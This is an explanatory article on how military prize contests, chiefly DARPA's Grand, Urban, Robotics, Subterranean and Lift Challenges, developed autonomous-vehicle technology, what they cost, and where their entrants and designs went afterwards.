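# Open Prize Competitions and Military Autonomy: How Public Contests Supply People and Technology

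## What a prize competition is and why armed forces run them

A prize competition pays whoever achieves a stated result, instead of paying a chosen contractor to try. Stine (2009), in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*, a study for the US Congress, distinguishes such prizes, which aim at something nobody has yet done, from recognition prizes like the Nobel, which reward past work. Armies were early users of the method. Stine's first example is Napoleon's government, which offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for advancing troops and got a bottling process that led to canned food.

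Since 2004 armed forces, and more recently arms companies, have offered prizes for machines that drive, fly, search or fight without a human at the controls. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held the first contest, the Grand Challenge, in March 2004. It was a desert race for driverless vehicles with a $1 million prize. Contests for rescue robots, simulated dogfights and racing drones followed. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software to direct fleets of unmanned craft.

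### How a prize differs from a grant or a contract

A government that wants new technology usually pays someone to try to develop it. With a grant, it picks a researcher based on a proposal and funds the work, and the researcher owes an honest effort and a report. With a contract, it picks a firm and pays for a defined product or for the hours the firm works. A fixed-price contract moves some of the risk of failure to the firm, but officials must still choose the firm before they know who can do the job.

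Under a prize, the entrants carry most of that risk. DARPA (2026) told entrants in the Lift Challenge, a 2026 contest for drones that carry heavy loads, that it would not reimburse any costs, including the cost of designing the aircraft. The rules of the 2005 desert race likewise barred teams from charging expenses to a government contract. When no vehicle finished the 2004 course, DARPA kept its $1 million. The sponsor still bears the risk of choosing a bad target, since it could set one that nobody can meet or pay for something it cannot use.

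Prize competitions are also open to more teams, since entrants need no track record and no relationship with a purchasing office. Military sponsors mostly restrict entry by nationality, and those restrictions can change. DARPA's *Rules (Draft)* (2025) for the Lift Challenge limited entry to US citizens and permanent residents. By January, according to DARPA's *Lift Challenge now accepting applications* (2026), foreigners could join a team if an American person or company applied on the team's behalf and their country was not on the restricted list under US arms-export rules. Government and military teams could also enter, provided the government had not already paid for the design.

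Prize competitions differ most from grants and contracts in who owns the result. When the US government funds research through a grant or contract, it normally gets at least a licence to use the resulting inventions. In the Lift Challenge, DARPA claimed no intellectual property. The contest's manager, Phillip Smith, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that small firms and universities stay away if they think they must give up their best ideas without a contract in return. Under such terms, a military sponsor can run a successful contest and learn that a task is possible without owning any of the technology that achieved it. It then has to buy the winning design, or fund it further, like any other customer.

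Contests often combine prizes with contracts. Before its 2007 race through a mock town, DARPA signed contracts worth up to $1 million each with eleven of the teams, so public money funded some teams' work before the race.

### What a military sponsor hopes to gain

In a report to Congress on its 2005 race, DARPA (2006) listed three goals. One was to speed up work on sensors, navigation and control software, and on integrating them in one vehicle. Another was to draw in people "not previously associated with DoD programs or projects". The third was to change attitudes. DARPA hoped a vehicle that crossed rough ground at militarily useful speeds might "shift perceptions within the technical and operational communities", that is, among engineers who thought the problem too hard and officers who saw no use for the machine.

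A *capability pipeline* is the route by which technology shown in a contest reaches fielded military systems, and a *recruitment pipeline* is the route by which entrants come to work for armed forces or arms companies. A contest can feed one without feeding the other. For example, a student team's vehicle may have no military value, but one of the students may later become chief engineer at an arms company. Changes in attitude are harder to trace than either pipeline because they leave no contracts or employment records.

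DARPA also valued the direct comparison. Planners can watch many competing designs succeed or fail on the same course under the same rules, which they cannot do by reading proposals.

According to Stine, the main objections are that competition may discourage researchers from sharing what they know, that prizes are difficult to design and finance, and that many teams may duplicate each other's work. DARPA addressed the first objection in 2005 by requiring a technical paper from every team and publishing the papers. Duplication is unavoidable, because a sponsor that doesn't choose one team in advance will always have several teams working on the same problem. Even when a contest achieves any of the three goals, the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the contest, remains uncertain, since the engineers might have built the machine anyway.

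### The vocabulary of autonomous machines

*Autonomy* is a machine's ability to sense, decide and act on a task without a human directing each step. Teams in the 2005 race, for example, learned the exact route two hours before the start, and their vehicles had to drive its 132 miles with nobody steering.

The *autonomy stack*, the software that makes this possible, turns sensor data into movement through perception, position estimation, planning and control. On a desert road, perception detects a utility pole, position estimation tracks the vehicle's location when a tunnel blocks the satellite signal, planning sets a path past the pole, and control turns the wheel.

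Engineers increasingly build parts of the stack with *reinforcement learning*, training software by trial and error against a numerical reward. A program that flies a simulated racing drone might gain points for each gate it passes and lose points when it crashes, until after many attempts it flies the course well. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the loss of performance when software trained in simulation runs on a real machine. The same program may hit the first real gate because the simulator left out gusts of wind and camera blur.

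*Dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses. A drone that carries supplies to soldiers, for instance, can also deliver parcels to a remote village. *Transition* is the Pentagon's word for moving a technology from research into a funded military programme. A drone from the Lift Challenge would transition if, for example, the Marine Corps, which is looking for cargo drones, included it in its budget.

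### The American prize law

Congress gave the Pentagon the power to run these contests in October 1999, in what became section 2374a of title 10 of the US Code. At first only DARPA's director could exercise it. (DARPA's web page for the first race, *Congressional Mandate*, quotes a neighbouring section on prizes that promote science education, but the agency's report on the 2005 race relies on 2374a.) The original limits, according to an older text of the US Code, were $10 million in cash prizes in any fiscal year and $1 million in any one competition, unless the Under Secretary then responsible for acquisition approved more for that competition. DARPA needed that approval to raise the 2005 prize to $2 million.

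Congress has since loosened the law in almost every respect, as the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes* shows. In 2006 it extended the power to the Pentagon's research chief and to the army, navy and air force. In 2014 it replaced the yearly limit with a $10 million limit on each competition. It postponed the power's expiry date four times, then deleted it in 2017. In December 2021 it made the two changes that matter most for the contests of 2026. It allowed a prize to take the form of a procurement contract, and it allowed a prize to exceed $10 million if the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approved.

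The provision is now section 4025 in the U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. That Under Secretary must approve any prize worth more than $20 million and any competition that pays more than $2 million in cash. Congress doubled both approval thresholds in December 2025, and the law sets no maximum prize. If a contract awarded as a prize is worth more than $20 million, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 15 days.

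The approval requirement may have been a weak check on the largest contest so far. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million for software that translates a commander's spoken or typed intent into orders for unmanned vehicles. The unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and its acting director at the time, Emil Michael, was also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The announcement names no statute, but if the contest ran under section 4025, Michael had to approve a prize that his own unit was offering.

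Michael promised that companies able to perform would "move immediately into follow‑on contracts". A competition that rewards winners mainly with an order for their product, rather than a cash prize, is a *procurement contest*. Such contests are attractive to officials in a hurry because American law generally requires the Pentagon to buy through competition, and a prize competition meets that requirement under section 4025. Winning still may not lead to a sale. In guidance for an earlier drone contest, NSIN, a Pentagon network that worked with universities and start-ups, told companies that winners would be eligible for a follow-on prototype agreement but not guaranteed one.

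A bill in the House of Representatives would tie prizes more closely to buyers. A May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a three-year pilot in which the Defense Innovation Unit could award prizes of up to $15 million. Prizes above $2 million would need the Under Secretary's approval unless a purchasing office elsewhere in the Pentagon paid at least half of the amount over $2 million. An office that helped fund a prize presumably has more reason to buy the result.

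### What DARPA has paid

DARPA has released a list of 25 prize payments from fiscal years 2013 to 2023, totaling about $34.2 million. About a third of the money went to contests for machines that move by themselves: $7.45 million for the Subterranean Challenge, in which robots explored tunnels and caves, and $3.5 million for the Robotics Challenge, for disaster-response robots. Contests in sharing or holding on to radio frequencies accounted for more, $12.95 million, and the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help, for $6.75 million. The rest went to contests on various subjects, including rocket launches, the design of an infantry fighting vehicle and forecasts of the spread of the chikungunya virus.

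The prizes are a small part of what the contests cost. DARPA released budget figures alongside the list, and for the larger contests the comparison looks like this:

| Contest | Prize money | Budget | Prizes as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge (2005 prize) | $2.0m | $21.0m | 10% |
| Urban Challenge (2007) | $3.5m | $25.2m | 14% |
| Robotics Challenge | $3.5m | $91.6m | 4% |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | $6.75m | $57.1m | 12% |
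| Subterranean Challenge | $7.45m | $82.3m | 9% |

Much of the remainder paid for event contractors, equipment and the direct funding of teams. In the Robotics Challenge, a single contract with the robot maker Boston Dynamics cost $7 million, twice the entire purse. People who say a prize bought a breakthrough for a few million dollars therefore leave out most of what the sponsor spent and everything the entrants spent. Prizes have also grown. The $100 million on offer in January 2026 is nearly three times the total that DARPA's list records for eleven years.

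### The Lift Challenge of 2026

DARPA still runs the older kind of contest, which offers cash prizes. Its Lift Challenge asked for a drone weighing less than 55 pounds that could fly a course of five nautical miles, carrying four times its own weight for the first four miles and no payload for the last. Ordinary multirotor drones carry about their own weight or less. DARPA told entrants that autonomy was not the focus of this contest.

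DARPA's *Lift Challenge results* (2026) show how steeply a field can shrink. The agency received 489 applications and invited 132 teams. Of those, 76 checked in at the National Museum of the US Air Force in Ohio in August, and five completed a scored run. Avidrone's aircraft, the best of them, lifted 3.84 times its weight. Under the rules in DARPA's *A National Competition for Novel Drone Designs*, a winner that lifted less than four times its weight received half the advertised prize, so Avidrone collected $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million. DARPA paid out $4 million of a possible $6.5 million.

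DARPA awarded $1.5 million of that money on the judgement of its own programme managers, including $500,000 to a team whose aircraft lifted 9.63 times its weight but never finished a scored run. That aircraft may well have been the most interesting one there. But awarding money this way departs from paying only for a stated result, and it gives the sponsor back some of the discretion that a prize is supposed to remove.

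It is not yet clear what the armed forces will get from the contest. DARPA has promised research funding for small businesses and introductions to investors. Avidrone, which has Canadian operations and an office in Maryland, plans a version of its winning Katana for defence and industrial customers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Avidrone’s Katana Wins DARPA Lift Challenge, Company Plans Commercialized Version*. A second competition in summer 2028 will double the minimum load and the distance, according to DARPA's *Lift Challenge* page.

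### Four questions for every contest

Contests as different as a desert race and a $100 million software trial can be compared by asking the same four questions about each. The first is who could enter, because nationality rules and the cost of taking part determine whose skills a contest develops, and in which countries. The second is what was published. Open papers and code help the whole field, including rivals and armed groups, while secrecy keeps the benefit with the entrants or the sponsor. The third is where the participants went afterwards, whether to arms companies, to civilian firms or back to university. The fourth is what the military got, measured by orders and fielded systems rather than records broken on the day.

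## The DARPA Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge, 2004 to 2007

DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, two across the Mojave Desert and one through a mock town in California. They followed from Congress's goal, set in October 2000, that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. No vehicle came close to finishing the first race, but five finished the second and six finished the third.

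| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles in a mock town |
| Teams applying | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 within the time limit | 6 |
| Prizes paid | none | $2 million | $3.5 million |

### The goal for 2015

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, set "a goal" of making a third of "operational ground combat vehicles" unmanned, and counted remote-controlled vehicles as unmanned. It defined operational ground combat vehicles as those the army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new vehicles. A driverless supply truck would not have counted, although DARPA later chose its race routes and tasks to resemble supply missions. Accounts of the races often overstate the goal. Nextgov's *A race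 to the technological frontier*, published in February 2007, described it as an order to make a third of the Pentagon's ground vehicles autonomous.

By the time of the races, moving supplies had become the more urgent problem because roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, many of them in convoys. Driverless trucks would put fewer people at risk. DARPA had recently gained the power to award prizes, and in 2003 it decided to use that power to address this problem.

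### The desert races

DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for 2004 opened the contest to American companies, universities and individuals. Foreigners could take part only as members of a team with an American leader. DARPA barred federal organisations, including the military academies, so cadets, who were future users of the machines, could not enter as a team. Teams paid their own costs and kept their inventions, and DARPA did not promise the winner a contract.

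On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles lined up to race from Barstow, California. One hit a fence, another backed up after encountering sagebrush, and several never moved. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, a converted Hummer, went farthest, covering about 7 of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast and got stuck. The next day DARPA announced a second race, and it later doubled the prize to $2 million.

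The second contest drew 195 applications, from 36 states and three foreign countries. Only 35 came from teams that had applied before. The permit for the desert route allowed no more than 25 vehicles, so DARPA had to cut the field in stages:

- 136 teams sent a five-minute video of their vehicle, and at least two DARPA staff members scored each one.
- Pairs of officials visited 118 teams in May 2005 and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles.
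- DARPA invited 40 teams to a qualifying event at a California speedway, then added three more after a second round of visits, making 43 semi-finalists.
- The semi-finalists drove a course of about 2.5 miles that included a narrow gate and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals. DARPA sent 23 teams on to the race.

DARPA reported that scores from the videos and visits matched later performance well, which suggests a sponsor can screen many teams cheaply before it pays for a full trial.

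In 2005 only a US citizen could lead a team and win the prize money, but foreign companies and teams still took part. Volkswagen of America's research laboratory led the group that modified Stanford's vehicle, and a team from Ottawa reached the semi-finals. Teams also had to submit technical papers describing their vehicles' sensors, computing and test plans, which people of any nationality could read and learn from. In 2004 teams had been able to put trade secrets in an attachment that DARPA withheld.

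Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won on 8 October 2005 in 6 hours 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from a team in Metairie, Louisiana, also finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth finisher was TerraMax, a large truck entered by the military truck maker Oshkosh. Officials stopped it at sunset and let it finish the next morning. It averaged 10.2 miles an hour.

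All but one of the 23 starters in 2005 matched or beat the best distance of 2004. The two courses differed, so this comparison might overstate the progress, but Stanford's test records also show progress. In December 2004 its vehicle drove 8.5 miles of the original 2004 course, farther than any vehicle had gone in the race. By July 2005 it could cover nearly all of that course, though with six failures that would each have ended a real race.

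### How Stanley drove itself

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in the boot. DARPA gave each team the route as a file of 2,935 map points, which marked out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide and set a width and speed limit for each stretch. Because the route across the desert was already chosen, the vehicle's task was to find safe ground inside the corridor and drive over it quickly. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) described in *Stanley* how the software did this, from sensor readings to movements of the steering wheel.

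The software first calculated where the vehicle was and which way it pointed, using a statistical filter that combined satellite positions, motion sensor readings and wheel speeds 100 times a second. When the satellite signal disappeared, the filter's calculations relied on the assumption that the vehicle was moving in the direction it faced. That usually kept the error to centimetres during outages of up to two minutes.

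Five lasers measured the ground ahead of the vehicle, out to about 22 metres. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than about 15 centimetres. But an error of less than half a degree in the vehicle's estimated tilt could make a flat road register as an obstacle, and in early tests the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

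The team noticed that these false gaps grew with the time between the two measurements, so it had the software estimate the probability that each gap was real, giving less weight to gaps between readings taken further apart in time. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as safe terrain and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings to separate the two as well as possible. On fresh test data, the share of drivable ground marked as blocked fell to 0.002%.

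Stanley's lasers gave it a view of 22 metres, enough to drive safely at 25 miles an hour, but the team thought it would need 35 to win. A colour camera supplied the extra range. The software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had found safe, then looked for similar colours farther away, often out to 70 metres. It relearned continually as the car moved, so it could adapt from tarmac to grass in under a second. Because colour is an unreliable guide to obstacles, the camera influenced only the speed. If it showed no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on the lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly behind Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm.

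Ten times a second, the planning software compared many paths that differed in how far and how sharply the car would shift left or right. It penalised paths for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor or straying from the centre of the road, and chose the one with the lowest penalty. The car's speed was the lowest of three limits, one set by the planned path, one by the roughness and slope of the ground, and one by any faults in the system. To decide how much to slow down after a bump, the software used settings fitted to a human driver's behaviour on rough roads.

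The last step turned the chosen path into a steering angle. Leaving out corrections for skidding and delay, the rule was:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(k·x / u)

Here ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, x is the front wheels' sideways distance from the path, u is the speed, and k is a constant that sets how strongly the car corrects. The first term points the wheels along the path and the second turns them back towards it. With k set to 1, a car half a metre off the path steers back at about 3 degrees when travelling at 10 metres a second, and at nearly 6 degrees when travelling at half that speed. The gentler correction at high speed keeps the car from swerving.

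Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times during the race, and the car swerved noticeably four times to avoid obstacles that did not exist. But it did more than follow the map. On Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road near the finish, it drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the line DARPA had supplied. Thrun and colleagues believed that following that line would probably have ended the race.

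DARPA called the event "in large measure a software race", since every starter was mechanically capable of finishing. It had told teams before both races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the course. Stanford used a production car and commercial sensors, and spent its effort on programming and testing. It measured progress by how far the car drove between failures that would have forced a human to take over. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005, and the car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without any such failure. The parts of Stanford's software exchanged data through a toolkit that Carnegie Mellon, its main rival, had made public.

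The military would have gained little by buying a copy of Stanford's car, Stanley, because most of the achievement lay in methods that Stanford had published and in the skills of about 50 people, who were free to work elsewhere.

In its report to Congress, DARPA wrote that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged ground at militarily relevant distances and speeds. That claim is fair for an empty, mapped corridor, but Stanley could not drive in traffic. When it caught up with Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander, officials halted the slower vehicle so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley's software also could not tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA acknowledged that operating safely around people and other vehicles remained unsolved.

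### What the 2005 race cost

DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 contest and $2 million on the prize, which was about 20% of the $9.8 million total. The total comes to about $228,000 for each semi-finalist and $426,000 for each vehicle that started the race. Divided among all 195 applicants, it is about $50,000 a team, which is very little for a working robot vehicle, but 77 of those applicants never got as far as a site visit.

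The $21 million budget that DARPA later released for the Grand Challenge is more than twice the $9.8 million figure, but it probably also covers the 2004 race, for which DARPA bought much of the equipment it reused in 2005. The $9.8 million may still be too low, because DARPA's list of what the money bought includes contractors, surveys and the rental of 30 pickup trucks, but not the salaries of the roughly 100 government employees who helped.

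These figures exclude what the teams spent, and estimates of that are sparse. The best indication comes from the next contest, when Ernest Hall, who led the University of Cincinnati's team, told Nextgov he was trying to do with $10,000 what others were doing with $1 million. Labour probably cost more than equipment. DARPA counted over 1,000 people on the 43 semi-finalist teams in 2005. If each gave 200 hours, at $50 an hour for an engineer's time, their work alone was worth $10 million, slightly more than DARPA's whole outlay. Those assumptions are probably conservative for the leading teams, which tested for months. The race cost the government little mainly because universities, companies and volunteers supplied most of the money and labour for development.

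### The Urban Challenge of 2007

The third race added traffic. DARPA (2006) announced that vehicles would carry out simulated supply missions over 60 miles of town streets in under six hours while obeying traffic laws. They would have to merge, cross busy junctions and reroute around blocked roads.

DARPA also changed its funding by giving eleven of the 89 teams development money in return for limited government rights to use their technology. The other teams entered at their own expense, as before. Hall complained that the money went to well-established teams that needed it least, while breakthroughs often come from outsiders. Tony Mordica, co-leader of a self-funded team from Missouri, thought it sensible to back the teams with the most potential, though he said even a small sum would have helped his own.

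The entrants had also become more professional. General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and Boeing all had teams, Raytheon joined a team with the robot maker iRobot, and every major carmaker sponsored at least one entrant.

The Urban Challenge final took place on 3 November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 35 teams reached the qualifying rounds and 11 reached the final, where 150 officials judged the driving using copies of the California driver's handbook. People drove about 30 other cars on the course to create traffic. Interference from a giant video screen disrupted the satellite receiver on Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, and almost kept it from starting. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, had the screen switched off. By mid-morning about half the vehicles were out of the race.

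Boss won the $2 million first prize, Stanford's Junior won $1 million for second place, and Virginia Tech's Odin won $500,000 for third. All three teams had received development money from DARPA, which makes the Urban Challenge weaker evidence than the 2005 race for what a prize can achieve by itself. The money did not necessarily decide the result, since DARPA had picked teams it expected to do well. Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's director of technology, also pointed out that Boss drew on years of research funded in the ordinary way.

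### Where the entrants went

Google hired the core of its self-driving car team from the races. In 2009 its co-founder Larry Page, who had flown in to watch the Urban Challenge, asked Sebastian Thrun, the leader of Stanford's 2005 team, to assemble a group. According to New Equipment Digest (2017), which reprinted a Bloomberg article, Thrun's first five hires were all Urban Challenge veterans. They included Urmson and Michael Montemerlo, who had worked on Stanley. In 2017 at least eight people from DARPA's races still worked at Waymo, which grew out of the project.

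Others started their own companies. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) listed eleven companies with veterans of the races among their founders or leaders. Nine worked on driverless cars, shuttles, delivery vehicles or lorries. The other two were Marble, which made delivery robots, and Vantage Robotics, which made camera drones. Urmson co-founded Aurora after leaving Google, and Bryan Salesky, who had led software for Boss, co-founded Argo AI, in which Ford committed to invest up to $1 billion. Kyle Vogt, who as a student had helped build a self-driving pickup for the 2004 race, co-founded Cruise, which later became part of General Motors.

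No arms company appears on the list, but Shift covered the car industry and described its selection as incomplete. A list of founders also omits engineers who entered with General Dynamics or Lockheed Martin and then returned to their jobs there. Less is recorded about entrants who went into defence. In its ten-year retrospective, DARPA (2014) named two entrants with continuing military work, Oshkosh and Torc Robotics. Oshkosh was a military supplier before the races. Torc, a company of Virginia Tech alumni, had worked on Odin and was developing autonomous vehicles for the Marine Corps, but it later left that field. Torc's *14 Years After the DARPA Urban Challenge* describes a company "singularly focused" on long-distance freight with Daimler. The best-known entrants thus went overwhelmingly to civilian companies, but the number who went into defence is unknown.

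Money and timing seem to explain much of this. DARPA had promised entrants no contract, and General Motors, Carnegie Mellon's main sponsor, went bankrupt in 2009. Larry Burns, then GM's head of research, recalled that carmakers expected self-driving technology to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Google had cash and wanted to start at once. According to Tether, "the Google people came in with the money" once the races had shown the task was possible.

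DARPA reached the new people it was looking for. In 2006 it told Congress that its programme managers were receiving proposals from people who had never worked with the agency, and that graduate applicants were citing the race as a reason to study robotics. It gave no numbers for either group. The race attracted people to a military problem but did not keep them working for the military.

### What the military got

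One of the most influential pieces of hardware came from a team that did not finish the 2005 race. David Hall and his brother, who ran the home audio company Velodyne, entered as Team DAD with a spinning sensor that used 64 lasers to scan in every direction. Their vehicle stopped after 26 miles. DARPA reported that the team was exploring interest among military customers, but the brothers soon found buyers among other contestants. According to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025), the sensor became the industry standard for self-driving cars at $75,000 each, and competition has since cut the price of such devices to a few hundred dollars. Any military, including those of America's rivals, can benefit from the lower price.

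Oshkosh provided the most direct route from the contests to the military. The company adapted technology from TerraMax to its Palletized Load System, a heavy supply truck that carries 16.5 tons, and showed a driverless version to the army in Yuma, Arizona, in January 2006. DARPA told Congress that the technology had "transitioned", but it had not done so in the Pentagon's usual sense, because the army had not yet funded a programme to buy the driverless version. DARPA added that the original truck had served in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Nextgov repeated this a year later but omitted the word "original", so readers could easily have concluded that driverless trucks were already being used in war.

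The army eventually funded a programme, and in 2017 it began testing "leader-follower" convoys, in which soldiers drive the first truck and unmanned trucks follow. The aim was for three soldiers to control nine loaded trucks, according to the U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC*. Microwave Journal's *US Army Awards Oshkosh $49M to Bring Autonomous Technology to Battlefield* reports that Oshkosh won a $49 million contract covering an initial 70 sets of autonomy equipment. It is unclear how much of TerraMax went into these trucks. Breaking Defense (2023) described the project as a combination of Oshkosh's vehicles, autonomy kits from another company, Robotic Research, and government-owned software.

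An army official had described the system in Defense Daily's *Army Leader-Follower Program Heading For Large Exercise; Nearing Production Readiness* as close to ready for production, but in 2023 the army ended the programme after six years and began returning the trucks to ordinary service. It started again that December. Higgins (2023), in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, reported agreements worth $14.8 million with three companies, each to supply four prototypes. Janes, the defence publisher, later reported that the army had narrowed the choice to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra (formerly Robotic Research), and that the lack of a regular budget could delay the final selection.

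Officers expect the trucks to let a division's transport companies deliver 50% more, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* reported that the army aims to field the first prototypes in early fiscal year 2028. That would be almost 22 years after Oshkosh's demonstration in Yuma, which used the same family of truck.

Some of the civilian expertise is now returning to military work. Carnegie Robotics is a spin-off from the university that won the Urban Challenge. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Kodiak Robotics, a developer of self-driving lorries for civilian freight, a contract worth about $50 million to automate army ground vehicles. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, had worked on Google's car project. His career suggests that the races may still benefit the armed forces indirectly, years later, through skills that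 private investors paid to develop. But the Pentagon has to buy those skills at a commercial price, from companies with other customers.

### The missed goal

The armed forces did not meet the goal for 2015, even though Congress had set an easier standard by counting remote-controlled vehicles. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, before the programme had produced the combat vehicles that the goal was meant to cover, and a prize for driving software could not make up for their absence.

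Its successors have fared little better. In 2020, five years after the deadline, the army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was still experimental, with no approved plan to buy anything, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. By 2024 Oshkosh was one of four companies competing to build it, according to the report's 2025 edition. The army dropped the programme in May 2025 because of its complexity and rising cost. Susan Collins, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake" in Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. By August the army had begun a cheaper effort based on commercial vehicles, capped at $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

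In 2014 DARPA conceded that the races' effects were not easy to quantify, but said that defence and commercial applications were "proliferating". Shift Magazine quoted a bolder DARPA statement, which credited the races with bringing together the researchers who would make driverless fleets "a near certainty" by about 2025. The prediction was about right for civilian transport. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in 2025, according to Buntz. The army, meanwhile, was still preparing to field its first prototype trucks.

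## DARPA's rescue-robot and underground contests and their foreign teams

In 2005 only an American could lead a team in DARPA's desert race, but in two of its later robot contests foreign teams competed under their own leaders. A South Korean university won the Robotics Challenge (2012 to 2015), for robots that can work in damaged buildings. Australia's national science agency tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021), for robots that search tunnels and caves.

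| | Robotics Challenge final | Subterranean Challenge final |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | June 2015, Pomona, California | September 2021, Louisville, Kentucky |
| Teams | 23 | 8 with real robots, 9 in simulation |
| Task | eight repair and rescue jobs in an hour | find and locate hidden objects in an hour |
| Winner | KAIST, 8 points in 44 min 28 s | CERBERUS, 23 points, on a tie-break |
| First prize | $2 million | $2 million |

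### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA started the Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. On its contest pages, DARPA asked for robots that could use tools and vehicles made for people, and that people with little or no robotics training could operate. It wanted an operator to be able to say "open the door" and leave the robot to find the handle and apply the right force. DARPA called this task-level autonomy, in contrast to teleoperation, where a person controls each movement.

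After a simulated round in June 2013, 16 teams brought robots to a Florida speedway that December. The robots attempted eight tasks, such as climbing a ladder, cutting through a wall and closing valves, worth up to 32 points in total. SCHAFT, a start-up from Tokyo, scored 27, seven more than the next team. DARPA offered the top eight teams up to $1 million each to continue.

For the 2015 final, DARPA removed the power cords and safety ropes, joined the tasks into one course and repeatedly degraded the radio link. Each completed task earned one point. Three teams finished all eight, so time decided their order. KAIST, a research university in Daejeon, came first, followed by Florida's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue. KAIST's robot, DRC-Hubo, could switch between walking and rolling on wheels, which IEEE Spectrum considered the key to its victory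 because many walking robots fell over. Lockheed Martin's team scored two points, and four teams scored none.

The robots did less by themselves than DARPA had hoped. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' accounts and found that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. To turn a valve, an operator typically marked it in a camera image. Software then calculated the valve's exact position and size and ran a plan written for that one task. The software also kept the robot balanced, and the operator could correct its footsteps. None of the robots could have carried out an instruction like "turn valve 204" in an unfamiliar building.

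Operator mistakes caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task for each of the top six teams, even though the operators had practised for months. Small changes also caused trouble, as when KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among teams that tried every task, only the two with Carnegie Mellon members would have got through both days without people physically rescuing their robots. The winner was not one of those two, so the judgement is a useful corrective to the final ranking, although Atkeson belonged to one of them.

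### The underground search problem

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into a course that their members had not seen and could not enter. The robots looked for objects such as dummy survivors, electrical boxes and a source of carbon dioxide. *NeBula* (2021), a paper by a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the basic scoring rule, which gave a team one point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. Only one person on each team could control the robots or see their data during the run.

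The first difficulty was working out a robot's position, because satellite signals do not reach underground. A robot can compare each laser scan of the walls with the one before, work out how far it has moved, and add the new scan to a map. Every comparison contains a small error, and the errors accumulate, though software can reduce them when the robot recognises a place it has already visited. DARPA measured all positions from markers on the starting gate, so a mistake there affected every later position. If a robot misjudges its heading at the gate by an angle θ, an object at distance d will appear about d × sin θ to one side. For an error of one degree and an object 300 metres away, that is 5.2 metres, enough to lose the point even if the map is otherwise perfect.

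Rock and bends in the passages also block radio. Robots could drop small relay radios behind them, but they still lost contact and then had to choose routes and avoid obstacles on their own. They also had to send back their findings, since an object counted only if the report left the course within the hour. A robot that kept exploring might find more objects but run out of time to report them.

One supervisor oversaw several robots, so the robots also had to divide up the search. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes the options that the Australian team, CSIRO Data61, gave its supervisor. The supervisor could drive a robot directly, give it points to reach, direct the group while software assigned tasks among the robots, or leave them to work on their own. The team found that directing the group worked best, because the supervisor didn't have to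 steer every robot but could still use their judgement to influence the search.

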